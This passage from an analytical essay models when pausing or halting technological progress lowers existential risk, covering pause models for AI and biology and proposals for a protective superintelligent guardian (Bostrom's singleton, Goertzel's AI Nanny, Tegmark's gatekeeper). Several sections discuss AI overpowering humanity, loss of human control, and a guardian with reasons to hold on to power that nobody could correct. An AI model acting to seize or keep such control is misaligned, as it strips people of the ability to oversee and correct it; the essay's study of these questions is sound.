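As g increases, the first term falls and the second rises, and their total is lowest at g = √(s/k), where they are equal. Take s = 0.0002 (a hazard of 0.02% a year), k = 0.5 and D = 2, which again means growth by a factor of about 7.4.

| Growth rate | Years to cross | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| 1% | 200 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
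| 2% | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4% | 50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 8% | 25 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.085 |

The best speed is 2% a year. Going at either half or twice that speed adds a quarter to the total risk. The best speed can't be zero, because the time spent crossing grows without limit as growth approaches zero, and so does the state risk, however small s is.

The best speed can be very low, however. If s were 0.1% a year, it would be about 4.5%. If s were one in a million, it would be about 0.14%, and technology would take five centuries to double. 2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but in this example slowing down lowers the risk for any civilisation growing faster than √(s/k). Nobody has measured s or k, so we don't know whether the world is growing faster or slower than that.

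Suppose the transition risk rises in proportion to speed, as in Russian roulette, where each pull of the trigger carries the same risk however quickly the pulls follow one another. The hazard per unit of time is then s + k·g, where g is the speed of progress, s is the risk that doesn't depend on speed, and k is the risk added by each unit of progress. Covering a distance D takes time D/g, so the total hazard is D(s/g + k). Going faster always lowers this total, so there is no best speed, but the total never falls below D·k.

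The example also assumes that all danger ends after the crossing. Under that assumption, a permanently halted civilisation takes 200 years to accumulate the 0.04 of risk that the civilisation growing at 2% accumulates during its crossing. The halted civilisation's total risk is lower until then and higher afterwards. If half the original state risk remains after the crossing, halting is safer for 300 years. If all of it remains, the crossing adds transition risk without reducing state risk, so halting is always safer.

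### Pausing science before a biological danger

People more often propose a temporary pause than a permanent halt. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), a later version of the 2023 paper mentioned above, examines the speed of science when a new biological danger may be coming. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supposes that science will soon let terrorists design viruses deadlier than any in nature, and that the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe will then jump. He calls the period after this jump the time of perils, using the phrase only for biological dangers.

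A one-year pause before the jump would postpone it by a year, but would also lose a year's progress in health and income. Clancy uses an economic model to compare the historical benefits of science with forecasts of the harm. The forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 170 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a good record of predicting near-term events, and the rest were experts on the relevant subjects. They debated and revised their answers in several rounds.

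The table gives their median forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The last two columns show the yearly risks these medians imply.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year, 2030–2050 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

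In the experts' figures, the danger is high before the middle of the century and much lower after it. This supports the idea of a temporary danger, but only weakly, because the questions concern a disaster that humanity would survive and a series of medians may not match what any one expert expects.

In Clancy's model, the benefits of science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers can't end civilisation and add less than about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly death rate. With today's population, that is about 12 million extra deaths a year, roughly a fifth of current deaths. He finds that the tournament's forecasts fall well below this level, so the risk of pandemics that can't end civilisation, even terrible ones, does not justify slowing science down.

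The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times that of the superforecasters, whereas the two groups' mortality forecasts differ only by a factor of 20. In one version of his model, if the experts' figures are right, faster science is undesirable for anyone who thinks humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

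This argument thus leads people who care most about the distant future to the opposite conclusion from the earlier argument against stagnation. The two arguments differ in when the danger begins and whether it ends. Suppose the jump brings an extinction risk of 0.02% a year.

- If the danger lasts forever once it has begun, a one-year pause beforehand spares humanity one year of it.
- If it lasts until science has advanced a further fifty years, the same pause only moves the dangerous half-century back by a year, and the total stays at about 1%.
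- If the pause comes after the danger has begun, humanity spends 51 years in it instead of fifty, and the total rises slightly.
- If protection will come from somewhere that the pause does not affect, the pause again spares humanity one year of danger.

Clancy takes the last possibility seriously. Universities still do most fundamental research in biology, while companies drive progress in AI. If AI will produce the defences against engineered viruses, faster academic science could lead to the weapons sooner without speeding up the defences. He also considers the opposite case, in which science itself ends the dangerous period and people should try to get through it quickly.

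Stopping only the dangerous research would be better than any of these if it were possible. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that it was not, because useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate. Von Neumann thought only ending all technological progress would work. He said attempts to keep military science secret had succeeded for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could now be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. This is a case for delay rather than a halt, and it depends on protection arriving during those years.

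### When is a month's pause in AI worth it?

Gan's model of AI development covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Half of the hazard comes from operating the current AI and half from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research lowers both risks.

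Suppose a developer pauses and afterwards follows the same path that it would have followed anyway. Three quantities then determine whether a short pause lowers the total hazard:

- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead.
- w is the hazard per month of standing still with the present AI.
- m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes.

The pause saves about mA per month and costs w, so it lowers the total hazard if mA is greater than w.

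Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example has 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. That makes A about 1.386 at the start. The hazard of standing still at that point is only 0.00235 a month, because the first AI is by far the least dangerous. With m = 0.086, pausing for a month at the start reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. A twelve-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

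Gan chose the value of m to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate of what regulation could achieve, so the fall to 40% is not independent evidence that pausing works. The lowest m that would justify an early pause is more informative. On Gan's figures, a month of research would have to remove more than about 0.17% of later hazard, a fiftieth of the assumed amount. This threshold does not depend on the 75%, because scaling down the whole hazard reduces A and w in the same proportion.

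A pause becomes less useful the longer development has gone on, because the current AI is more dangerous to live with and less hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. In the model, a month's pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9. That limit moves to month 16.7 if the developer shifts its capability researchers' computing power into safety research, and to month 14.8 if it uses all its computing power to serve customers. Almost the whole period has passed by then, but three quarters of the danger falls in its last three months.

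It is sometimes better to delay a pause than to start it immediately. If stronger AIs make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learn early on no longer applies to later systems, the best time to begin a one-year pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at once. If only one of these conditions holds, waiting gains little or nothing.

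Gan also considers the case where safety research achieves nothing. Slowing development then increases the risk, because people spend longer with each AI and still take every step. In this case, rules that extend the 18 months to 30 by limiting research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

In the same circumstances, however, a complete one-year pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer then moves faster through the later, more dangerous stages. This is the state-risk argument for speed, applied to the period after the pause. The result depends on the model's assumption that ζ is 1, meaning that the hazard of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If ζ is above 1, the faster progress after the pause adds danger and could cancel the benefit.

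Gan's calculation also stops when the most capable AI arrives, because Gan assumes that an AI still under control by then can help keep its successors safe. If it can't, the early pause protects people during only the first part of the danger.

### Counting only people alive today

In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when launching a superintelligence would most benefit people who already exist. He leaves out future generations, so his results concern individual lives rather than humanity's long-run survival. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

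On those terms, a launch could be worthwhile even with a 97% chance of killing everyone. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than they have now.

When people can choose the launch date, the best delay in Bostrom's models is usually months or a few years. Long delays make sense only if safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very quickly, a short wait captures most of the benefit, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after people have built a system they can study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before launch.

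The short delays depend heavily on whose survival counts. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and the risk halves at regular intervals while people wait. Someone with 40 years to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. With its present technology, humanity might face an extinction risk of only 0.01% a year, or 1% a century. The table gives the delay that maximises the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. These are illustrative calculations, not results from Bostrom's paper.

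| Launch risk halves every | Best delay for a person with 40 years left | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 7 months | 15 months |
| Year | 4 years | 12 years |
| 5 years | 9 years | 47 years |
| 50 years | none | 306 years |

The middle column shows the pattern Bostrom describes, with short delays when progress is fast or very slow. In the last column, the delay keeps growing as progress slows. Both columns follow the same rule: wait as long as waiting reduces the launch risk by more than the danger it adds. Ageing is a large state risk for individuals, but it is not an existential risk. A person who cares about humanity's survival should therefore be prepared to wait much longer than one who only wants to live to see the result.

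The longest delays in the table assume that safety research keeps halving the risk for centuries, which strongly favors waiting. If the gains soon ran out, as Bostrom expects, there would be no reason to keep waiting. He also thinks a real pause could backfire in several ways, according to Mindplex. It could drive development underground or into the military, and some countries might cheat. Unused computing power could make later progress explosive, and a temporary pause might become permanent.

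### How could anyone tell which kind of risk it is?

Most of these results depend on the balance between state risk and transition risk, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes an equal split. The best evidence would come from periods in which people kept using a technology without developing it further. If the danger continued at the same rate, it would be state risk, and if it faded, it would be transition risk.

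For nuclear weapons, such evidence points mainly to state risk. In January 1995, Russian forces briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, although the Cold War arms race had ended and neither side had just invented a new weapon. False alarms like this could happen in any year in which countries keep missiles ready to launch. A full record of close calls would strengthen this conclusion if they rose and fell with the number of weapons on alert, but would suggest more transition risk if they clustered around the arrival of new kinds of weapon. The public record is too short and incomplete to show how much of the danger is of each kind, and new inventions could still add transition risk, for instance by making a country doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike.

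Accidents and deliberate attacks involving engineered pathogens probably behave differently. An accident during an experiment is a transition risk, and banning such experiments would remove it. If the accident rate per experiment stayed constant as the number of experiments grew, ζ would be about 1 for this danger. If the rate rose because laboratories were overstretched, ζ would be higher.

The danger of an attack depends on how many people can make a pathogen, and it continues after research stops. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work rather than access to materials. Researchers could therefore test whether people without specialist training can carry out the necessary steps on harmless organisms, using only existing methods and equipment. If they can, the state risk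 already exists, and a halt would leave it in place. If they succeed only with newer tools, a halt might still come in time to prevent it. The test would have to be repeated, since skills can spread and equipment can get cheaper even without new discoveries.

For AI, developers could record how often a system does something seriously harmful each month after its release, while its capabilities and number of users stay about the same. A high rate that soon fell as people found and corrected the faults would suggest transition risk. A steady rate would suggest state risk, especially for systems that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. Comparing releases that came close together with releases further apart would give some idea of ζ. But all of this evidence would come from systems that people had managed to control, and the system that matters most might be the first one they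 fail to control.

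## Would a protective superintelligence end the danger or prolong it?

The growth models do not include a protective superintelligence. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, a world that freezes its technology keeps the hazard it had when progress stopped. Their later model also lets people reduce the hazard by giving up consumption, but nobody in it can search every laboratory on Earth or take every missile off alert. A protective superintelligence might be able to do both, so the hazard could fall a long way without further technological progress.

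Take the danger that someone deliberately releases an engineered pathogen. The hazard per year is roughly

(people able to make it) × (yearly chance that each one tries) × (chance that an attempt kills everyone).

Suppose 10,000 people are able to make the pathogen, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten would succeed. The hazard is then 0.1% a year. If a guardian stops 99 attempts in every 100, the hazard falls to 0.001% without any change in what people know how to make. But if ten million people had the ability, the same guardian would leave a hazard of about 1% a year, ten times what the smaller group posed with no guardian at all. The more people a technology empowers, the closer to perfect the control has to be. (These numbers are invented.)

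A protective superintelligence is itself a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define technology broadly, so in their terms a halt under such a guardian would freeze the world at a level of technology that includes it, where the hazard could be much lower than today's. But humanity would first have to survive building the guardian, which may be the most dangerous step in the time of perils, since Ord estimates that artificial intelligence is the largest single source of existential risk.

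### Three kinds of halt

What a halt does to the hazard depends on what the guardian forbids.

| Kind of halt | Danger from new inventions | Danger from existing technology | New defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare freeze | Ends | Continues | None |
| Policed freeze | Ends | Falls as far as policing can reduce it | None |
| Selective halt | Falls, if the guardian can tell which inventions are dangerous | Falls as defences improve | Keep arriving |

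A bare freeze bars new technology but does nothing about existing weapons and pathogens. Missiles stay on alert, and anyone who can already make a dangerous pathogen still can. The argument against stagnation is about this kind of halt, the only one of the three that clearly prolongs the time of perils. Even so, each year of the freeze might be safer than a year of progress.

Under a policed freeze, the guardian also controls what people do with the technology they have. It might dismantle arsenals, watch laboratories and intercept attackers. The outcome depends on the residual hazard, the hazard from human activity that remains while the guardian is in control. If that hazard is very low and stays low, the time of perils is over. The hypothesis is only that risk will fall to a lasting low level, and control could bring this about just as invention could.

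A selective halt bars dangerous technology while work on vaccines, disease detection and other protection continues. It could end the danger sooner than unrestricted progress would, because the defences arrive without the new threats. But dangerous and protective research are hard to tell apart. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, notes that research into cheaper vaccine manufacturing might also make pathogens easier to produce. The essay also warns that bans tend to stop the wrong people. If governments outlawed the use of lasers to enrich uranium, companies that wanted to generate power would comply, while North Korea might not. A superintelligence able to enforce its rules everywhere would prevent such evasion, but it would still have to predict what an invention could lead to.

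### Bostrom's global controller

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a world government, a dominant superpower or a superintelligent machine. In principle, it could stop arms races and enforce safety rules that no country could enforce alone.

Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* why such control might be necessary. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer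 greatly themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He uses "devastation" to mean something well short of extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's people, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened to kill everyone.

He considers four ways of protecting a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing the world as a whole. He expects little from changing motives. Halving the number of people who would willingly destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%, because we don't know whether a catastrophe would take one such person or thousands. If it would take far fewer people than are willing, removing half of the willing makes no difference.

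Better policing could deal with weapons that anyone can make. Bostrom imagines everyone on Earth wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. An AI would check the recordings for signs of an attack. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with threats from states, for instance by ordering them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and using inspections to check that they had.

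Police and treaties would do little to prevent an honest mistake. In 1954, American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. If a similar error ever concealed a danger to the whole planet, police and treaties would be useless, since everyone involved would have agreed that the experiment was worth the risk. A superintelligence might notice the error, and a halt to new research would prevent the experiment altogether. The risk of such mistakes is perhaps the best reason for a guardian to restrict new research even after it has the world under control.

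Bostrom favours slowing the most dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones, but he doesn't want a general halt. He thinks policing and global governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities and make it safe for research to continue.

In his terms, a vulnerability "closes" when protective technology makes the damage affordable to prevent, or when people lose the ability to cause it. Governance "stabilises" the world while the vulnerability is still open. Both lower the hazard, but an open vulnerability becomes dangerous again as soon as the guardian fails. A policed freeze would depend on the guardian for as long as it lasted, whereas a selective halt might gradually make the guardian less necessary.

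Some vulnerabilities may be permanent. Bostrom suspects that no technology will ever give adequate protection against nuclear weapons. If he is right, technological progress alone wouldn't make humanity safe, and we would always need some form of control.

### The AI Nanny, the gatekeeper and the protector

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine guardian with a fixed term in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. He expected a "Singularity", when AI would advance far beyond human intelligence with unpredictable results. The Nanny would delay this while people worked out how to go through it safely. It would be smarter than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots, but it would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence.

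The Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Until then it would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. It would also avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. This design comes closest to a selective halt. Goertzel takes as a premise that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable, but the abstract of his 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also mentions a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

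Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that a Nanny would be any easier to build than the superintelligence it was supposed to delay. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger form of this objection because he thought it much harder to preserve an AI's goals through radical self-improvement than to build a system that hardly modifies itself.

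That seems right, but people would still have to specify a Nanny's goals correctly, and it would be too powerful for anyone to correct by force. Goertzel's safeguard is to make it open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its instructions, though he admits that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

After the handover in 200 years, people would still have to create an intelligence greater than the Nanny's, so the Nanny would only postpone that risk. The delay would be worthwhile only if people used it to make creating that intelligence safer, and if the Nanny did not add more danger than they removed.

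The physicist Max Tegmark describes two other guardians in *Life 3.0* (2017), among a dozen scenarios for life after superintelligence. His "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating another, while interfering as little as possible otherwise. People live alongside helpful robots of slightly less than human intelligence, but the gatekeeper holds back technological progress forever. His "protector god" looks after human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

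| Proposal | What it would control | What happens to technology | Meant to be temporary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's global controller | Weapons, attackers and relations between states | Most research continues | No term set |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Existing dangers and threatening inventions | Research that might threaten its work stops | Yes, at most 200 years |
| Tegmark's gatekeeper | The creation of another superintelligence | Progress held back permanently | No |
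| Tegmark's protector god | Threats to human happiness | No general halt | No term set |

The gatekeeper, a machine that interfered only to prevent a rival, would give the least protection. It would remove the danger from further superintelligence but leave much of the rest of the time of perils in place. It might let people fight a nuclear war, for example, or develop new pathogens with the tools it allowed them. A guardian could therefore limit technology forever without having the task of keeping people alive.

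### Does it matter that Thorstad leaves AI out?

Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis doesn't cover any of these proposals. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he says he will not address the argument that AI could end the danger, for example by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic called its omission of AI very unsatisfactory. The critic thought AI was the main reason most people believed the time of perils hypothesis, so a paper that left it out was attacking a straw man. A defender replied that a paper should be about one thing. The defender said the AI argument usually assumes that a machine with almost godlike powers will arrive soon, and that rebutting this would take a great deal of work. The defender thought the paper's important result was that reducing existential risk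 has astronomical value only if the hypothesis is true.

The critic replied that Thorstad could have stopped at that result, but instead he spends about a dozen pages on three arguments for the hypothesis and then draws conclusions as if he had refuted it. The defender said those three arguments were the most popular in the academic literature, but conceded that the AI argument deserved more than a footnote.

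Leaving out a protective superintelligence does not affect Thorstad's mathematics, which shows what follows if the danger is long or short. It does limit his verdict that the hypothesis is poorly supported, since he examined only the support from wisdom, wealth and space settlement. His reply about political unity also doesn't apply to a superintelligent guardian, which would lower the risk by controlling what people can do, regardless of how much they cared about the risk.

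The AI argument still needs a lot more support, because it requires someone to build a system powerful enough to control the world, give it the right goals, and keep both its power and its goals intact for a very long time. Most people who put existential risk near 20% a century do so largely because they think an AI could overpower humanity. Such an AI could probably also police humanity, so they can't dismiss a protective AI merely as too powerful to be realistic. People who do think an AI that powerful is unrealistic have less reason to believe that the present danger is so high.

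### Could a global controller make things worse?

A protective superintelligence might create greater dangers than it removed. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes this argument about a world government with the powers Bostrom describes. Such a government would have to stay in power to reduce existential risk, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and find scapegoats. It would probably restrict far more technology than safety required, because a static society is easier to rule than a changing one. It would also want superior weapons and AI for itself, and might seek the inventions it was supposed to suppress.

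The essay adds that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Many states subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming within their own borders, where no other country prevents reform. A world government might serve a narrow group just as readily, with no rival left to limit the damage.

The essay cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. It acknowledges that no such event has reached even Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity. These examples show that states can commit enormous crimes, but not that a world government would raise existential risk overall. Showing that would require comparing the danger such a government added with the danger it removed, and nobody has measured either.

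Several readers objected in the comments that the essay treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. Bostrom does say his argument gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but he adds that other considerations might outweigh it. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, political progress could stop for good, because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative.

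One commenter argued that if humanity is in a time of perils, it might need unusually strict surveillance of certain activities only until the danger passed. The commenter added that a properly designed authority would understand that staying in power was not always best for the world. The essayist replied that this works only if people have a reliable way to take back the authority's powers, and that Bostrom had not offered one.

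Another commenter thought that a state with immensely powerful AI would not need to kill dissenters, since they could not threaten it. The author agreed that a perfectly well-meaning superintelligence would run the world well, but replied that this is irrelevant to whether we should give more power to the governments we have.

Many of the essay's examples involve rulers who depend on soldiers, officials and favoured groups, and who persecute others to keep their support. A superintelligent guardian might not need anyone's support, in which case it would lack some of the motives that make human tyrants so violent. But it would have the same reason to hold on to power, whatever its goals were. People have outlived or overthrown their human tyrants, whereas a guardian with bad goals might last as long as humanity did.

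### Surviving without progress

Bostrom's standard for success is more demanding than keeping humanity alive, the standard used so far. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists "permanent stagnation" alongside extinction as a form of existential catastrophe. Humanity stagnates in this sense if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. In the later paper on vulnerable worlds, he says that humanity would lose so much from a complete stop to technological development that the stop would count as an existential catastrophe "in its own right".

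A guardian could therefore keep every person safe for a million years and still cause a catastrophe by this measure. Goertzel's Nanny would avoid this if it stepped down on time, but Tegmark's gatekeeper probably would not. It also matters a great deal whether people could later instruct a guardian to lift the halt, because then the stagnation would not be permanent.

The valuation depends on how much humanity might lose. Suppose a technologically mature civilisation would be worth a million times as much as a stagnant one, perhaps because it could support far more people with far better lives. Stagnation would then lose 99.9999% of the possible value, almost as much as extinction. Someone who maximised expected value would give up a guaranteed safe but stagnant future for a 1% chance of the mature one, even if the other 99% was extinction. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt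 the valuation.

Some reject it because they think technology has already gone far enough. Goertzel puts the writers Bill McKibben and Bill Joy in this group, and describes the "Terrans" of Hugo de Garis's book *The Artilect War*, who value humanity's continued existence above all else. Rupert Read and his co-author, who prefer a long-lived steady state to endless growth, would presumably agree that a society can flourish without reaching the limits of technology.

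Others think we do no wrong, and lose nothing, when possible people never come to exist, so for them most of the supposed loss disappears. They could still object to a halt for the sake of people alive now, who will die of ageing and disease that better medicine might have prevented. Unlike a bare freeze, a guardian that allowed medical research would avoid much of this objection.

The valuation also assumes that a mature civilisation could last. If danger keeps rising with technology, humanity may never reach maturity or may be destroyed soon after, so halting progress would give up very little. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concedes that if technology brought high risk and little benefit, the best course might even be to return to pre-industrial farming.

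## How long could humanity survive under a guardian that halts progress?

There seems to be no published model of how long humanity could survive under a guardian that stopped progress. The illustrative calculations below apply the hazard-rate method from the published growth models to a guardian, using assumed inputs.

A natural disaster could still kill everyone during a halt. People could misuse existing technology in some way that the guardian did not prevent. The guardian could also fail, and its failure could be fatal. Let n be the natural hazard per year, r the residual hazard from human activity, f the yearly rate at which the guardian fails, and q the chance that a failure kills everyone. The total hazard is

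h = n + r + qf.

Failures that people survive don't count towards h, because the formula assumes that someone restores the halt at once. If h is constant, the mean survival time is again 1/h and the half-life is about 0.693/h.

| Total hazard per year | Mean survival (years) | Half-life (years) | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
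| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 36.8% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 69,315 | 90.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 | about 603,000 | 98.9% | 31.7% |

The last row uses the tightest bound on the natural extinction rate. If the natural hazard is that high, a guardian could match this row only by preventing every human-made catastrophe and never failing fatally. The true rate may be much lower, and a guardian might reduce it further, for instance by deflecting asteroids, if the halt left it the means to do so. But progress might reduce natural risk too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave this out of their model and say that including it would only strengthen their case for growth.

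The largest term in h matters far more than the others. If n and r are each one in a million a year and the guardian fails fatally at a rate of one in 10,000 a year, humanity can expect to last about 9,800 years. Removing all natural and residual hazard would add only about 200 years.

### The danger that people would still pose

As in the earlier pathogen example, r depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how often they would try. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2018) uses E for the number of people or groups able to end civilisation and P for the yearly chance that each of them does so. The half-life of civilisation is then about 0.7/(E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he counted people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques from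 2008 to 2015 and found that at most about 180,000 had published five or more.

Even with optimistic values of P, Sotos gets a median survival time of decades to centuries. His model pessimistically assumes that the first attempt to end civilisation succeeds. It also estimates how long a civilisation can communicate with other stars, and people might outlive that ability. The extinction hazard should therefore be lower than his figures imply.

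The model still shows roughly how well a guardian would have to police the world. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-100-million chance of acting in a given year, the hazard would be 0.18% a year and the half-life about 385 years. To cut the hazard to one in a million a year, the guardian could let through only one attempt in 1,800.

Halting technological progress would not keep E constant, because more people could still learn existing techniques. Sotos calculates that if E grew by 1% a year, a half-life of 600 years would shrink to about 190. A guardian would therefore have to limit the spread of existing techniques as well as the discovery of new ones, or get steadily better at stopping attacks.

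Sotos also says that E could include machines capable of ending civilisation, and the guardian would be one. It might reduce everyone else's P almost to zero, but its own P would remain, and nobody could police it. In the formula for h, the guardian's P is qf.

### How long might a guardian last?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of f for a guardian, or for any global regime supported by advanced AI. Some argue that f could be very low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that human regimes struggle to keep their supporters loyal, whereas AI might allow a regime to store and copy its values. AI might also let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. With no rival states and these tools to protect it, a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time.

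How long humanity could survive under such a guardian is much less clear. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, revisits its author's earlier claim that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. It calls the case for this claim "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report backs it.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 a year means an average lifetime of 10,000 years, far longer than human institutions have lasted. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* counts the empire from Augustus to 476 in the west and 1453 in the east, which gives about 500 years and just under 1,500. The same article cites a finding that 43 of 69 emperors died violently. The empire could survive the loss of an emperor because someone else took the throne. A guardian might have backup copies, but copies with the same goals could share the same fault.

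Having no rivals may also protect a regime less than one would expect. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* describes a computer model of agrarian states in which the first states collapse after about 500 years and their successors after about 200. Rivals annex most states, while about 30% collapse from within when the elite outgrows its opportunities. The largest empires have few neighbours strong enough to invade them, but they all collapse from within. A machine wouldn't have an elite competing for positions, so we can't apply these figures to it directly, but they do show that a regime can be free of outside threats and still be short-lived. An average lifetime of 200 years corresponds to a failure rate of 0.5% a year, fifty times the one in 10,000 assumed above.

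The failure rate may not be constant either. *Cliophysics*, a statistical study of how long political systems last, finds that many countries have a U-shaped rate. A new system is fragile, a settled one changes less often, and an old one becomes fragile again as it loses legitimacy. Machines often fail in a similar pattern, early from faulty design and late from wear. If a guardian had a 1% chance of failing in each of its first fifty years, it would have a 39% chance of failing during that period, however reliable it became later.

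Civilisations may also become safer as they age. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) describes a possible history in which civilisations face many early threats, then face a roughly constant risk of destruction by outside events, and finally become much harder to destroy. That last change might come from a move from biological to artificial life, or from machines that can run for very long periods without error. If this safety requires new technology, a halt to progress would keep humanity in the middle phase.

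Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the danger keeps falling fast enough, as *Survival Strategies* (2008) also finds. Suppose the rate of fatal guardian failure starts at one in 10,000 a year and halves every thousand years. The rate then adds up to 0.144 over all future time, which gives humanity an 87% chance of never dying from this cause. Someone would have to keep improving the guardian to make the danger fall fast enough, and each change might introduce a new fault.

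*Survival Strategies* also gives a reason to doubt that one guardian is the right design. It observes that the structures that endure, living or not, tend to be numerous and varied, while a single intelligent system faces substantial barriers to long survival. According to the paper, a civilisation that wants to last has to watch for internal as well as external threats.

### The crossover horizon

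Whether a halt is safer than progress depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose humanity can resume progress at once, with a one-off risk p of existential catastrophe followed by a low constant hazard L. Its chance of surviving to time T is (1 − p)e^(−LT). Under the halt the chance is e^(−hT). The halt gives better odds when

e^(−hT) > (1 − p)e^(−LT).

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging, and assuming that h is larger than L, gives

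T < −ln(1 − p)/(h − L).

The right-hand side is the crossover horizon. Until that date, humanity is more likely to be alive if it halted than if it moved on, and after that date it is less likely. If h is no larger than L, halting gives humanity the higher chance of being alive at every date.

If p is one in six, Ord's figure for the coming century, then −ln(1 − p) is 0.182. The crossover comes after about 182 years if h exceeds L by 0.001, and after about 18,200 years if the difference is 0.00001. The table gives the horizon in years for other values.

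| Excess hazard under the halt (h − L) | p = 1% | p = 1 in 6 | p = 50% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 182 | 693 | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 1,823 | 6,931 | 13,863 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,005 | 18,232 | 69,315 | 138,629 |
| 1 in a million | 10,050 | 182,322 | 693,147 | 1,386,294 |

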